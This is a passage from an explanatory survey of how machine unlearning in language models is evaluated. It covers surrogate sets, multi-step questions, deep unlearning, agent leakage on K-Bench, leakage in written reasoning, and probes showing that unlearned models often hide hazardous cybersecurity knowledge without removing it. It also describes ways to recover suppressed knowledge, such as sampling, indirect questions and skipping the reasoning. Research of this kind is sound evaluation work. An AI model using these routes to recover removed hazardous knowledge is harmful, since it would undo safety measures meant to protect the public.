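They first train a copy of that model further on the forget set alone. If a new sentence becomes more probable under the copy, they infer that the forget set contains something relevant to that sentence. For the invented author Mara Quintel, extra training on her biography should raise the probability of "The novelist spent her first years beside the Tagus" but not of a sentence about bicycle repair.

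They then have the model continue a sentence from the forget set and revise the result over several rounds. Each round pushes the text away from the forget set's embeddings and rephrases it in natural language, favouring words that the further-trained copy finds likely. A finished sentence $x$ enters the surrogate set only if

$$P_{\text{further}}(x)-P_{\text{before}}(x)>\tau_1,\qquad \mathrm{distance}(x)>\tau_2,\qquad P_{\text{before}}(x)>\tau_3.$$

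The first condition keeps sentences that the forget set helps to predict, and the third removes gibberish. In the main experiments, each surrogate sentence had to gain more from the extra training than the bottom quarter of forget-set sentences did. It also had to be at least 1.5 times as far from its nearest neighbours in the forget set as a typical forget-set sentence is.

This distance is between embeddings, and sentences can be far apart while sharing many words. When Jia and colleagues sorted Book X into topics by word frequency, 87% of the surrogate sentences fell into its five largest topics. A second sorting tool, which uses embeddings, put 63% of them outside every topic. But when the researchers ran that tool on Book X and the retain set together, 90% of the surrogate sentences fell into topics made up mostly of Book X sentences, even though the retain set is more than fifty times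 as large as the book. This is fair evidence that the surrogate sentences are related to the book.

If the aim is to remove everything the model could have learned from Book X, the model should forget the novel and the surrogate set equally. The tester scores one unlearned model on both sets with the same metric. If the metric shows successful forgetting on the novel but not on the surrogate set, a good score on the novel is not enough to certify that the knowledge is gone. One such case discredits the metric for this purpose, so a surrogate set of about 100 sentences is enough. Similar scores on both sets don't prove that the metric works, because it may still miss knowledge in some other way.

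### What counts as a disagreement

Jia and colleagues ran the test on three models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, and three forget sets: Book X, toxic comments from a news comment platform, and the biology text that accompanies WMDP. They unlearned each forget set from each model with both NPO and RMU, then scored each of the 18 resulting models with seven metrics. A scenario is one combination of forget set, model, unlearning method and metric, so there are $3\times3\times2\times7=126$ scenarios.

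For each scenario they calculated the standardised mean difference

$$d=\frac{\bar m_{\text{surrogate}}-\bar m_{\text{forget}}}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{surrogate}}^2+s_{\text{forget}}^2}{2}},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average score on a set, $s_{\text{surrogate}}$ and $s_{\text{forget}}$ are the standard deviations of the scores, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation for two sets of equal size. They compared the 100 surrogate sentences with 100 random sentences from the forget set, repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results. The two sets disagree if $d$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Higher scores mean less successful unlearning, so a positive $d$ means that the surrogate set looks less forgotten.

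Suppose a metric averages 0.30 on the forget set (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.42 on the surrogate set (standard deviation 0.22). The pooled standard deviation is about 0.20, so $d$ is $0.12/0.20=0.6$ and the scenario counts as a disagreement. If the surrogate average were 0.38, $d$ would be 0.4 and the scenario would count as consistent.

A difference of 0.5 is moderate. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a random surrogate sentence outscores a random forget-set sentence about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The largest likelihood gap, 2.13 for Llama and NPO on Book X, corresponds to about 93%.

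### Results by dataset and metric

The scores disagreed in 77 of the 126 scenarios, or 61.1%. This is a share of metric readings, not of models that failed to forget. All 18 models had at least one disagreement. In 68 of the 77 scenarios, the surrogate set looked less forgotten than the forget set, and in the other nine it looked more forgotten.

The seven metrics all work on sentences:

- Likelihood is the probability that the model gives a sentence.
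- The zlib ratio adjusts likelihood for how far a compression program can shrink the sentence.
- Min-K% Prob is the score from the fan fiction experiment, and Min-K%++ also allows for how probable the alternatives were.
- The memorisation score searches for a prompt that makes the model reproduce the sentence and counts the matching tokens.
- Orthogonalisation estimates from a little of the forget set how unlearning changed the model, reverses that change and measures likelihood again.
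- The logit lens reads a prediction from an earlier layer, in case only the later layers suppress the text.

These are the numbers of disagreements, with six scenarios for each metric on each dataset:

| Metric | Book X | Toxic comments | WMDP biology text | Total of 18 | Surrogate looked more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Likelihood | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
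| zlib ratio | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Min-K% Prob | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Min-K%++ | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Orthogonalisation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Logit lens | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| All metrics | 38 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 22 of 42 | 77 of 126 | 9 |

Half of the disagreements come from Book X, and in all 38 of those the surrogate set looked less forgotten. The evidence is much weaker for the toxic comments, where Zephyr had only one disagreement under each unlearning method. Both came from the zlib ratio, and in both the surrogate set looked more forgotten. The biology results are mixed. All six zlib ratios made the surrogate set look more forgotten, but orthogonalisation ranged from −4.10 for Llama with RMU to 3.44 for Qwen with NPO, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion from orthogonalisation.

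Jia and colleagues repeated the unlearning of Book X from Llama with NPO four times, using different random seeds, and found the gap every time. They also tried a smaller model, the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3-mini. Unlearning worked less well on it, and two metrics, orthogonalisation and the logit lens, barely distinguished Book X from the novels the model was supposed to keep. Those two metrics also showed no large gap on the surrogate set. A metric too crude to separate forgotten text from retained text will therefore look consistent on this test.

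The 61.1% also depends on how far the surrogate sentences must be from the forget set. When Jia and colleagues lowered the distance requirement for Llama from 1.5 times the typical distance to 1 times, most differences fell below 1 and some came close to zero. They see this as support for their hypothesis that the metrics depend on closeness to the forget set. It also means that the percentage describes sentences chosen to be difficult, and a random sample of text related to a novel might show disagreement less often.

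### Other sources of the gap

Machine-written text can distort several of these metrics whether or not a model has unlearned anything. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested membership inference on GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data is public. A simple score based on loss separated Wikipedia text in the training data from similar human-written text outside it with an AUC of 0.66. When they replaced the outside text with passages written by Llama 3.1, the AUC fell to 0.20. A value below 0.5 means the machine-written passages usually scored as more likely to be training data than the real training data did.

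A language model wrote the surrogate sentences, whereas Book X is a published novel. That difference alone might lead likelihood, Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++ to rate the surrogate set as better remembered. Only the zlib ratio mostly avoided this error in Naseh and Mireshghallah's tests, and it accounts for eight of the nine cases in which the surrogate set looked more forgotten. This pattern fits the explanation well for the biology text but less well for Book X, because the zlib ratio also showed the surrogate set as less forgotten in four of the six Book X scenarios.

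How the sentences were selected may also add to the gap. Jia and colleagues suggest setting $\tau_3$ to reject any sentence whose likelihood falls below the 25th percentile of the forget set. If the candidate sentences otherwise had the same normal distribution of likelihoods as the forget set, this cut alone would give a $d$ of about 0.48 before any unlearning. The real gap before unlearning could be larger, smaller or negative, since the model had already trained on the forget set. Scoring both sets on the original model would measure it, but the published comparison covers only the unlearned models.

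The metrics may also be accurate and the unlearning methods at fault. NPO acts on particular wordings, so it may leave related sentences alone. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, cite evidence for this from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025). After NPO, a model stopped producing the target answer but still gave paraphrases of it, because the probability taken from one wording had moved to others. Jia and colleagues accept that imperfect methods may explain their results, but they argue that a metric that checks only the forget set would still overstate success, because a good metric for copyright or safety should report the worst result across the forget set and related text.

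That reply is reasonable, but it changes what the test has found. A metric that gives a low score to forgotten sentences and a high score to remembered ones is working properly. The error is to score only the novel's sentences and then draw a conclusion about everything the model learned from them. A tester could correct this by applying the same metric to a wider range of text, if that text is part of what the developer meant to remove.

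### Whether a retrained model would pass

A sentence can be learnable from Book X without the model having needed Book X to learn it. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure called cross-influence to separate the two. For a training example $i$ and a different example $j$, it is

$$\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j],$$

where $A(D)$ is the range of models that training on $D$ can produce and $f(x_j)=y_j$ means that a model gets example $j$ right. Suppose a model trained on all 12 novels completes a sentence about a dragon's hoard correctly 80% of the time, and a model trained without Book X does so 75% of the time. Treating Book X as a single example, its cross-influence on that sentence is only 0.05, because the other novels teach nearly the same thing. Extra training on Book X might still raise the sentence's probability enough for it to enter the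 surrogate set.

The surrogate procedure measures the effect of training a model further on Book X. Cross-influence measures the effect of leaving the book out of training, so only cross-influence shows what a retrained reference model could do. Such models can do surprisingly well on related text. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without TOFU's forgotten authors still answered a considerable share of questions about them correctly, including some whose answers seemed hard to guess. The suggested reason is that the remaining authors resemble the forgotten ones.

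Jia and colleagues did not compare the unlearned model with a retrained one because retraining a large language model costs too much. That is true when the forget set was part of the model's original training data. But Llama was trained on Book X only during fine-tuning, on a collection of about 82 megabytes, so they could have fine-tuned a fresh copy without the book, as Maini and colleagues did for TOFU. If the fresh copy had scored as high on the surrogate set as the unlearned model did, the gap would be little evidence of what remained of Book X, whereas a much lower score would have made the case for leftover influence far stronger.

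### Deleting data and deleting knowledge

Jia and colleagues would accept the retrained model as the standard only for data-level unlearning, which aims to match it. They distinguish this from knowledge-level unlearning, which erases everything a model could learn or derive from the examples being forgotten. They say surrogate sets should not be used to test data-level unlearning, for example when handling a request to delete personal information. For copyright and safety, they think people usually want knowledge-level unlearning, which by definition covers the surrogate set. The developer then has to remove the knowledge even if other training data also teaches it.

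Triantafillou and colleagues draw a similar line but keep a retrained model on both sides of it. They call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. If $S$ is the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ is all the training data that expresses the concept, the two goals are

$$A(D\setminus S)\quad\text{and}\quad A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}).$$

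In the fan fiction experiment, $S$ is Book X. If the concept is the world of Book X, $S^{\text{full}}$ also includes the fan fiction about it. When the goal is to remove only the novel's influence, the model should still do well on the fan fiction, so a high Min-K% score there is the right result. When the goal is to remove the concept, the same score is a sign of failure.

The distinction affects how well methods work. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and others (2024) on removing corrupted training data. Algorithms designed to delete known examples failed badly when testers identified only some of the corrupted examples but expected the algorithms to undo the damage from all of them. A developer who supplies one novel and hopes to remove its whole fictional world faces much the same problem.

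But the definition that Jia and colleagues use is hard to apply in practice. A model could learn ordinary English, how to write dialogue and what dragons usually do from a fantasy novel, and no publisher would ask a developer to remove all that. Their procedure uses thresholds to set the boundary, but a rise in likelihood cannot show whether the model learned the plot of Book X or the conventions of the genre. The topic checks help, but they show shared subject matter, not dependence on protected or secret material.

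People also disagree about where the boundary should be. MUSE reflects the opposite choice. Its forget set contains the Harry Potter novels, but its retain set contains pages from a fan-written wiki about them. A method that removed the fictional world completely would do badly on that benchmark and well on a test with fan fiction. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Choosing among these is a policy decision that the training data can't settle.

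Listing the related knowledge in advance can make that decision visible. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues define a scope that includes rephrased statements, statements with the subject replaced, reversed relations and conclusions one step of reasoning away. They tested 15 unlearning methods on three datasets and found that the models still recalled paraphrased answers. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compares a narrow evaluation with a broader one on topics such as the Challenger disaster. Some models that seemed to have forgotten their topic under the narrow evaluation had not forgotten it at all under the broader one.

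These results support the main conclusion of Jia and colleagues without relying on machine-written surrogates or embedding distance. They also come closer to measuring retained capability, because none of the seven metrics in the Erasure Illusion study requires a model to answer a question or use a fact. Jia and colleagues excluded question-and-answer tests because nobody could write questions covering everything derivable from a forget set. Such a test would therefore be incomplete, but correct answers to even a few new questions about Book X are clearer evidence of usable knowledge than a high probability assigned to a sentence.

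## Questions that need reasoning and tasks that need planning

A question can be new to a model and still only ask for a removed fact in different words. Some researchers have gone further and asked questions that a model can answer only by combining the fact with other knowledge. They call each step in this reasoning a hop.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget Mara Quintel, who wrote the novel *The Salt Ledger*. The model also knows that the novel's hero is a lighthouse keeper named Tomas Vell. Answering "Who wrote *The Salt Ledger*?" takes one step. Answering "Who wrote the novel whose hero is Tomas Vell?" takes two, from Vell to the book and from the book to its author. After unlearning, the model may answer "I don't know" to the first question and "Mara Quintel" to the second.

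### Several steps, or another name

In an early experiment of this kind, *Breaking Chains* (2024), researchers erased single facts from two small open models and then asked multi-step questions that depended on those facts. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generated such questions automatically. They asked the original model about a person, such as Stephen King, and turned its replies into short statements like "King wrote *The Shining*". Then they asked about each new name in those statements, and repeated this until they had a map of facts the model could supply. Any chain of linked statements on the map gives a multi-step question.

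They applied 12 unlearning methods to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Each run removed two of the 200 famous people in an existing benchmark called RWKU. These are some of the results, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
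| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

The rise in accuracy from left to right is surprising. If a model answered the question about Vell by finding the book and then recalling its author, it could not be right more often than when it is asked for a book's author directly. Accuracy should fall with every extra step, as it did before unlearning. Either the models reached the answer another way, or the longer questions gave them more help.

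Longer questions contain more hints. A model with no particular knowledge of *The Shining* might guess Stephen King when a question mentions the winter caretaker of a hotel. But Shah and colleagues found almost the same averages on TOFU (20.6%, 26.8% and 33.7%), where the authors are invented and a model can't guess a famous name. The comparison doesn't include a retrained reference model, which would have shown how much guesswork remained.

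Two tests of the same model can also give very different results on TOFU. ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a helper model trained on the forget set, had a forget quality of 0.96, close to the maximum, but its model still answered 30.2% of the three-step questions.

The row for the prompt instruction is useful because the model certainly still has the knowledge. This method only tells the model, in the prompt, that it no longer knows the person, and doesn't change the weights. Yet the model answered only 28.5% of the three-step questions. Multi-step questions therefore reveal some suppressed knowledge but can miss most of it.

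Multi-step questions are not always the most revealing. The 12 methods averaged 38.3 on RWKU's own question set, which mixes several formats and includes hostile prompts, and 33.9 on three-step questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap means little by itself. The methods ranked similarly on both sets by how much they forgot, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

Changing names had a smaller effect. When Shah and colleagues replaced the intermediate name in two-step questions with another name for the same thing, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.4%. Prompting the models to work through the question step by step made almost no difference (26.9%).

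Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra leakage occurs because the two kinds of question use different parts of the network. They used a tool that translates activations into words to see where the original model identified each name. For a direct question, the author's name usually appeared in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning might disrupt the first lookup and miss the later one. This remains a hypothesis because the analysis shows where the original model finds its answers, not what unlearning changed.

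### Elimination and backward reasoning

A chain is only one form of reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions with questions in six logical forms. An elimination question requires the model to rule out some candidates and name the one left. A backward question requires it to infer from a false consequence that the premise is false.

They tested six unlearning methods on three models, 18 combinations in all, and measured the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed. On average, unlearning removed 44% on direct questions and 43% on chains, so chains were hardly more revealing than direct questions. In eight combinations, it removed more on chains than on direct questions. The average was lower for elimination questions (39%) and backward ones (34%), which suggests that knowledge is easier to recover with these forms.

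Some of that difference may come from the questions themselves. An elimination question narrows the answer to a few candidates, which makes guessing easier. One method left Llama 44% more accurate on backward questions than before. Unlearning can't have taught it the facts, so backward questions must partly measure something else, such as a changed tendency to answer one way or the other.

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the lost answers without retraining the models. After gradient ascent on Llama, sampling from the model's output probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely word recovered 42.4% of the direct answers and 56.3% of the multi-step ones. Multi-step answers were easier to recover in most, but not all, of their comparisons.

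The results depend on which forms of question the developer used for unlearning. If a developer trains a model to fail on multi-step questions, its failure on a multi-step test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *GONE* (2026) therefore uses only direct questions for unlearning and keeps the paraphrased, two-step and three-step questions for the test. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly uses one set of paraphrased questions to unlearn claims from scientific papers and a different set about the same claims for the test.

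### Deducing the fact from what remains

Removing a fact from a model may not help if the model can still infer it from other facts. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Ines is Mara Quintel's mother, but the model retains the facts that Rui is Mara's full brother and that Ines is Rui's mother. The removed fact follows from these two.

Wu and colleagues named the answer to this problem "deep unlearning" in 2024. As Qian and colleagues describe it, the aim is to stop a model from logically deducing the target fact from facts it retains. If $K$ is the set of retained facts and $C(K)$ is everything that follows from them under agreed rules, ordinary unlearning of a fact $t$ requires only that $t\notin K$, whereas deep unlearning requires

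$$t\notin C(K).$$

In the example, the developer has to remove one of the two facts about Rui as well. If the model also knows that Mara's maternal grandmother had only one child, Ines, the developer has to break a second route too. Logic doesn't determine which fact to remove from each route, and the people those facts concern may not have asked for anything to be removed.

The definition also conflicts with the retraining standard, since a model trained without the sentence about Mara's mother could make the same deduction. Deep unlearning suits a developer who wants the model never to state the fact, but someone still has to decide how far the ban extends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

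In real knowledge, unlike in a family tree, a related fact may make the target fact likely without proving it, and a model may be only fairly sure of the related fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) extended the test to such cases using large encyclopaedic datasets and a language model as judge, whose verdicts closely matched those of human experts. Related knowledge, including facts the model held with low confidence, considerably weakened unlearning even when the target fact seemed to be gone.

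Removing more of the related facts would further damage knowledge that the methods are supposed to leave alone. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on facts one link away from the forgotten person already fell from 98.9% to an average of 61.7%, and accuracy on facts two links away fell from 98.1% to 67.7%. Despite this loss, the models could still reach the person through indirect questions.

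### K-Bench: unlearned models as agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which work in rounds of writing down a thought, calling a tool such as a search engine and reading the result. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen unlearning methods in this setting. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, and chose 1,000 of them for the model to forget. The agent could search Wikipedia, look up a record or verify a detail, and had up to six rounds to answer a question such as "What is Robert Gill's date of birth?"

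In each experiment, they put the details in only one place: the model's weights, the prompt, a searchable collection of passages, or a database. They then looked for those details in the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls, the tool results, the retrieved passages, the final answer, and a summary they requested afterwards. If a detail appeared in any of these, they counted the question as a leak.

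Their main score combines forgetting with two kinds of damage:

$$\text{K-Score}=(1-L)\,(1-|\Delta_{\text{retain}}|)\,(1-\Delta_{\text{fail}}).$$

$L$ is the average leakage, where revealing part of an address, for example, counts as partial leakage. $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$ is the change in how much the agent reveals about people it should remember, and $\Delta_{\text{fail}}$ is any increase in the share of runs that the agent fails to finish properly. A model that reveals nothing because it has stopped working therefore gets a low score.

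The following results are for Llama with the details in its weights. The direct score measures recall when the tester simply asks the model, without tools.

| Model | Direct score | Four-choice accuracy | Agent leakage | Failed runs | K-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.78 | 100% | 0.77 | 46% | 0.23 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 59% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 95% | 0.39 | 31% | 0.45 |
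| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.57 | 95% | 0.07 | 98% | 0.18 |
| Retrained reference | 0.03 | 11% | 0.07 | 63% | 0.67 |

The questions sometimes revealed knowledge that the agent test missed. The model trained to say "I don't know" leaked almost nothing as an agent, but it picked the right detail from four options 95% of the time. It still had the knowledge but could no longer work as an agent. For NPO, the leakage of 0.39 gives a first factor of 0.61. Failures had not increased, so the middle factor must have been about 0.73, which means NPO had also changed what the agent revealed about the other people by about 27 points.

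The reference model scored 11% on the four-choice questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It didn't know the answers and must have favored the wrong options, so 25% is not the right target for this test. Its K-Score is also far from perfect, partly because retraining changes how the model treats the other people.

Two of the thirteen methods, ECO and O3, nearly eliminated leakage from Llama's weights without harming its answers about other people. ECO scrambles the person's name before the model processes the question, and O3 switches off the added weights that hold the details. Both were given exact information about which questions concerned people on the forget list. A real system would have to detect those questions, and O3 leaked more as detection became less accurate. ECO is designed to suppress the knowledge, which stays in the weights.

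A separate survey of twenty published methods on three models found none that demonstrably removed the details, and a different method led on each model. FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, led on Llama. Its K-Score of 0.763 was higher than the retrained reference's, so a high K-Score can't show that a model behaves as if it had never seen the data. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, at least half the agent's runs failed on either the people to forget or the people to remember. Sixteen of these were on Llama, but unaltered Llama also failed about half its runs, so the count exaggerates the damage the methods did there.

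The agent test differed most from question-and-answer scores when the details were stored outside the weights. The TOFU and MUSE tests found almost no leakage, while the Llama agent leaked 22% of the details from the prompt, 60% from the passages and 86% from the database. The TOFU and MUSE results were accurate for the weights, since nobody had put the details there, although Yu, Jiang and colleagues treat the difference as a gap in the older benchmarks. An auditor who wants to know whether a whole system still reveals someone's details needs the agent test, and the operator may need to delete a database record, because changing the weights can't remove it.

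A filter called StaR reduced the share of final answers containing the database detail from 83% to 46%, but total leakage stayed at 86% because the tool result still contained the correct value. The filter would therefore reduce exposure to users who see only the final answer, but not to anyone with access to the agent's log.

### Written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a test that scores only the answer can miss facts that appear in the reasoning. *R-TOFU* (2025) adapted TOFU to such models by adding step-by-step reasoning to its questions and scoring the steps as well as the answers. Unlearning methods aimed only at the final answer left substantial traces of the forgotten facts in the reasoning. Some models that appeared to have forgotten the facts also revealed them when made to skip or shorten the reasoning.

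K-Bench reports a related result for models that had not undergone unlearning. Six commercially available models returned their reasoning along with their answers. When the prompt contained personal details, those details appeared in the reasoning for 75% to 100% of questions. Nemotron-3-Nano, one of the six, included them in its reasoning for 88.5% of questions and in its answers for 53.5%.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

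A model that has forgotten when Mara Quintel was born can't work out how old she was when she published her first novel. If a user pastes in a page that says she was born in 1950 and published the novel in 1975, the model only has to subtract. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" because the prompt restores the knowledge the developer removed.

The model has not failed to unlearn in this case. The developer removed a date, not the ability to subtract, and a model that had never seen the biography would do just as well with the page in its prompt. Filtered models can also use documents that a user supplies. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues shows that recalling facts and using supplied text are partly separable, as it harmed answers from memory more than answers from text in the prompt.

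Some methods try to suppress a subject wherever the information comes from, with limited success so far. Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested ULD, trained to suppress the 1,000 people, on Qwen with those people's details in the prompt. Leakage fell only from 100% to 92%. On Llama, it fell from 31% to 11%, but the agent also stopped giving most of the details it was supposed to give about other people. These agents only had to copy a detail from the prompt, so the tests don't measure how well an unlearned model can reason with supplied facts.

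Whether supplied facts defeat the purpose of unlearning depends on what users lack without the model. If the developer wanted to protect a private address, a user who can paste in the address already has it, so the model reveals nothing new. If the developer wanted to stop people from carrying out a difficult project, the facts may be available elsewhere, and the model's main contribution may be to connect them. Removing facts leaves that contribution largely intact. In Yoon and colleagues' mathematics example, every new problem already supplies the facts, so unlearning can only remove the skill.

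### Removing a result and deriving it again

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a scientific result from a model and asking the model to derive it again. Yang wanted to distinguish discovery from recall, but the test is also relevant to unlearning, because a model that can rederive a removed result soon regains the capability.

The experimenter would first list the result's "forget-closure", which includes its statements and paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the chains of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct it. After making the model unlearn all of this, the experimenter would check for leaks with paraphrases, multi-step questions, probes and a little retraining. The model would then try to reconstruct the result using only permitted axioms and tools. Yang suggests starting with a theorem, where proof-checking software can judge the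 attempt, or with a known method for finding a string of characters in a text, where hidden test cases can judge it.

Deciding what to include in the closure is difficult. A theorem follows from the axioms, so a closure containing everything that entails it would include the axioms and leave the model nothing to work from. A closure that is too small leaves steps that the model can remember instead of deriving. A failure to derive the theorem is also hard to interpret, because unlearning may have damaged the model's general reasoning.

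Yang's paper proposes the design without experiments, and nobody appears to have published results from running it in full. The closest work is *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* by Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026). They used unlearning to suppress models' recall of well-known algorithms, then asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half of the algorithms, and the ones they did reinvent tended to be simple in structure or in their main idea.

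Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent, since unlearning may have left some direct knowledge behind. Any damage to reasoning would instead lower the rate. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged but prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name, and the recovery rate dropped by 19% to 39%. Since these models still had all the knowledge, part of the failure after unlearning may also come from losing a useful cue.

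### How much work tests planning

Almost no published work tests planning after unlearning. Most of the studies above use questions with a short, known answer, even when finding it takes several steps. Planning also requires a model to decide which facts it needs, put the steps in order and change course when one fails. Reinventing an algorithm is closer to planning, because the model has to design a procedure. K-Bench uses agents, but they only have to look up one personal detail. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also covers agents and groups of agents, reports that researchers have done less work on coordinating removal from a model with removal from its retrieval stores, caches and memory.

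K-Bench includes one accidental observation about planning. Two methods that edit activations made the Llama agent break down on many questions. In 97% of these failed runs, the agent wrote a correct plan to look the person up, then searched for the literal placeholder "<full name>" instead of the name. The search returned nothing, and the agent repeated itself until its rounds ran out. Leakage fell sharply in many of these tests, even though the agent could still plan and had lost only the ability to copy the name from its plan into the search.

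## Looking inside unlearned models: Anthropic's study of neurons and other probes

In the K-Bench tests, some agents planned the right search and then failed to fill in the person's name. Similarly, a language model computes its next word over dozens of layers, and an unlearning method can spoil the end of that computation while leaving the beginning intact. The intact part doesn't show in the answer, but someone who has the weights can look for it in the probabilities behind the answer, the layers that lead up to it, or the activations themselves.

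### Past the chosen answer

To answer a standard four-choice question, a model has to recall the fact and match it to the right letter. Unlearning may break only the second step. A tester can avoid this problem by removing the letters and measuring the probability the model assigns to each answer written out in full. TOFU's truth ratio uses the same idea: a model that always replies "I don't know" about Mara Quintel's birthplace may still assign Lisbon a higher probability than Porto. A model with no relevant knowledge should rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, unless right answers stand out for some other reason, such as length.

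Probabilities can stay high long after a model has stopped answering. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment on ordinary forgetting, in which researchers trained a model on one fact after another. They tracked the log-probability of a statement of each fact on a scale where 0 is its value in the original model and 1 its value just after the model learned the fact:

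$$\frac{\log p_{\text{now}}-\log p_{\text{original}}}{\log p_{\text{learned}}-\log p_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the three logarithms are −19, −40 and −10, the score is 21/30, or 0.7. Some facts had faded so far that the model answered every test question about them incorrectly, often giving the most recently learned fact instead. When the training had consisted of repeated statements, those facts still scored about 0.69. But such a score could reflect memorised wording, so ranking a right answer above wrong ones is better evidence of knowledge.

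A second approach reads the intermediate layers. Each layer adds something to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and the last step of the model turns the final list into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that last step early. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the matrix that produces the scores, the prediction at that layer is

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

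where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "Lisbon" leads at layer 20 of 32 and has vanished by layer 32, the later layers have suppressed it. If "Lisbon" never appears, the result is less clear, because early layers may hold information in a form that the last step can't read.

The third approach trains a probe. In the simplest case the probe is a logistic regression,

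$$\hat y=\sigma(w^\top h_\ell+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A tester fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, say activations from questions about authors born in Lisbon and authors born elsewhere, and then checks the probe on new ones. A probe can pick up information that the logit lens can't, because it learns where to look. It can also learn things from its labels that the model never knew.

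### The Anthropic study

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published through the Anthropic Fellows Program in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that various teams had modified through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

They worked with individual neurons, which need no extra training or labels. A neuron $i$ has a fixed vector $w_i$, and the input decides how strongly the neuron fires. Together the neurons of one layer change the residual stream by

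$$h\leftarrow h+\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the strength of firing on input $x$. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often fires on unrelated subjects. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks instead at what each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on questions about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. That looks like a jumble until one sees that it adds the word "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

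Facts are spread over many neurons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete each of 15 of the 18 test facts. When they deleted the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* this way, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A fluent wrong answer is therefore at least compatible with real removal, while a refusal or nonsense suggests something other than removal.

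The counts for the unlearned models also come from 凤凰网. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts on the 1,987-question test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Some models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, which on its own would look like complete success.

"Most" here means more than half, so these 14 models may still have lost a fair amount. The answers they "got right before" also probably included lucky guesses. Zephyr started at 42.9% in Li and colleagues' tests. If each answer comes from either knowledge or a random guess among four options, about 24% of its answers came from knowledge and another 19% were lucky guesses, which make up over two fifths of its right answers. A model that keeps the same preferences among answers after unlearning will repeat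 many of those guesses. The result is therefore strong evidence that unlearning left these preferences largely unchanged, but somewhat weaker evidence about how much knowledge the models retain. A model trained without cybersecurity text would show how often the right answer comes first by chance, but WMDP has no such reference model.

### Two kinds of hiding

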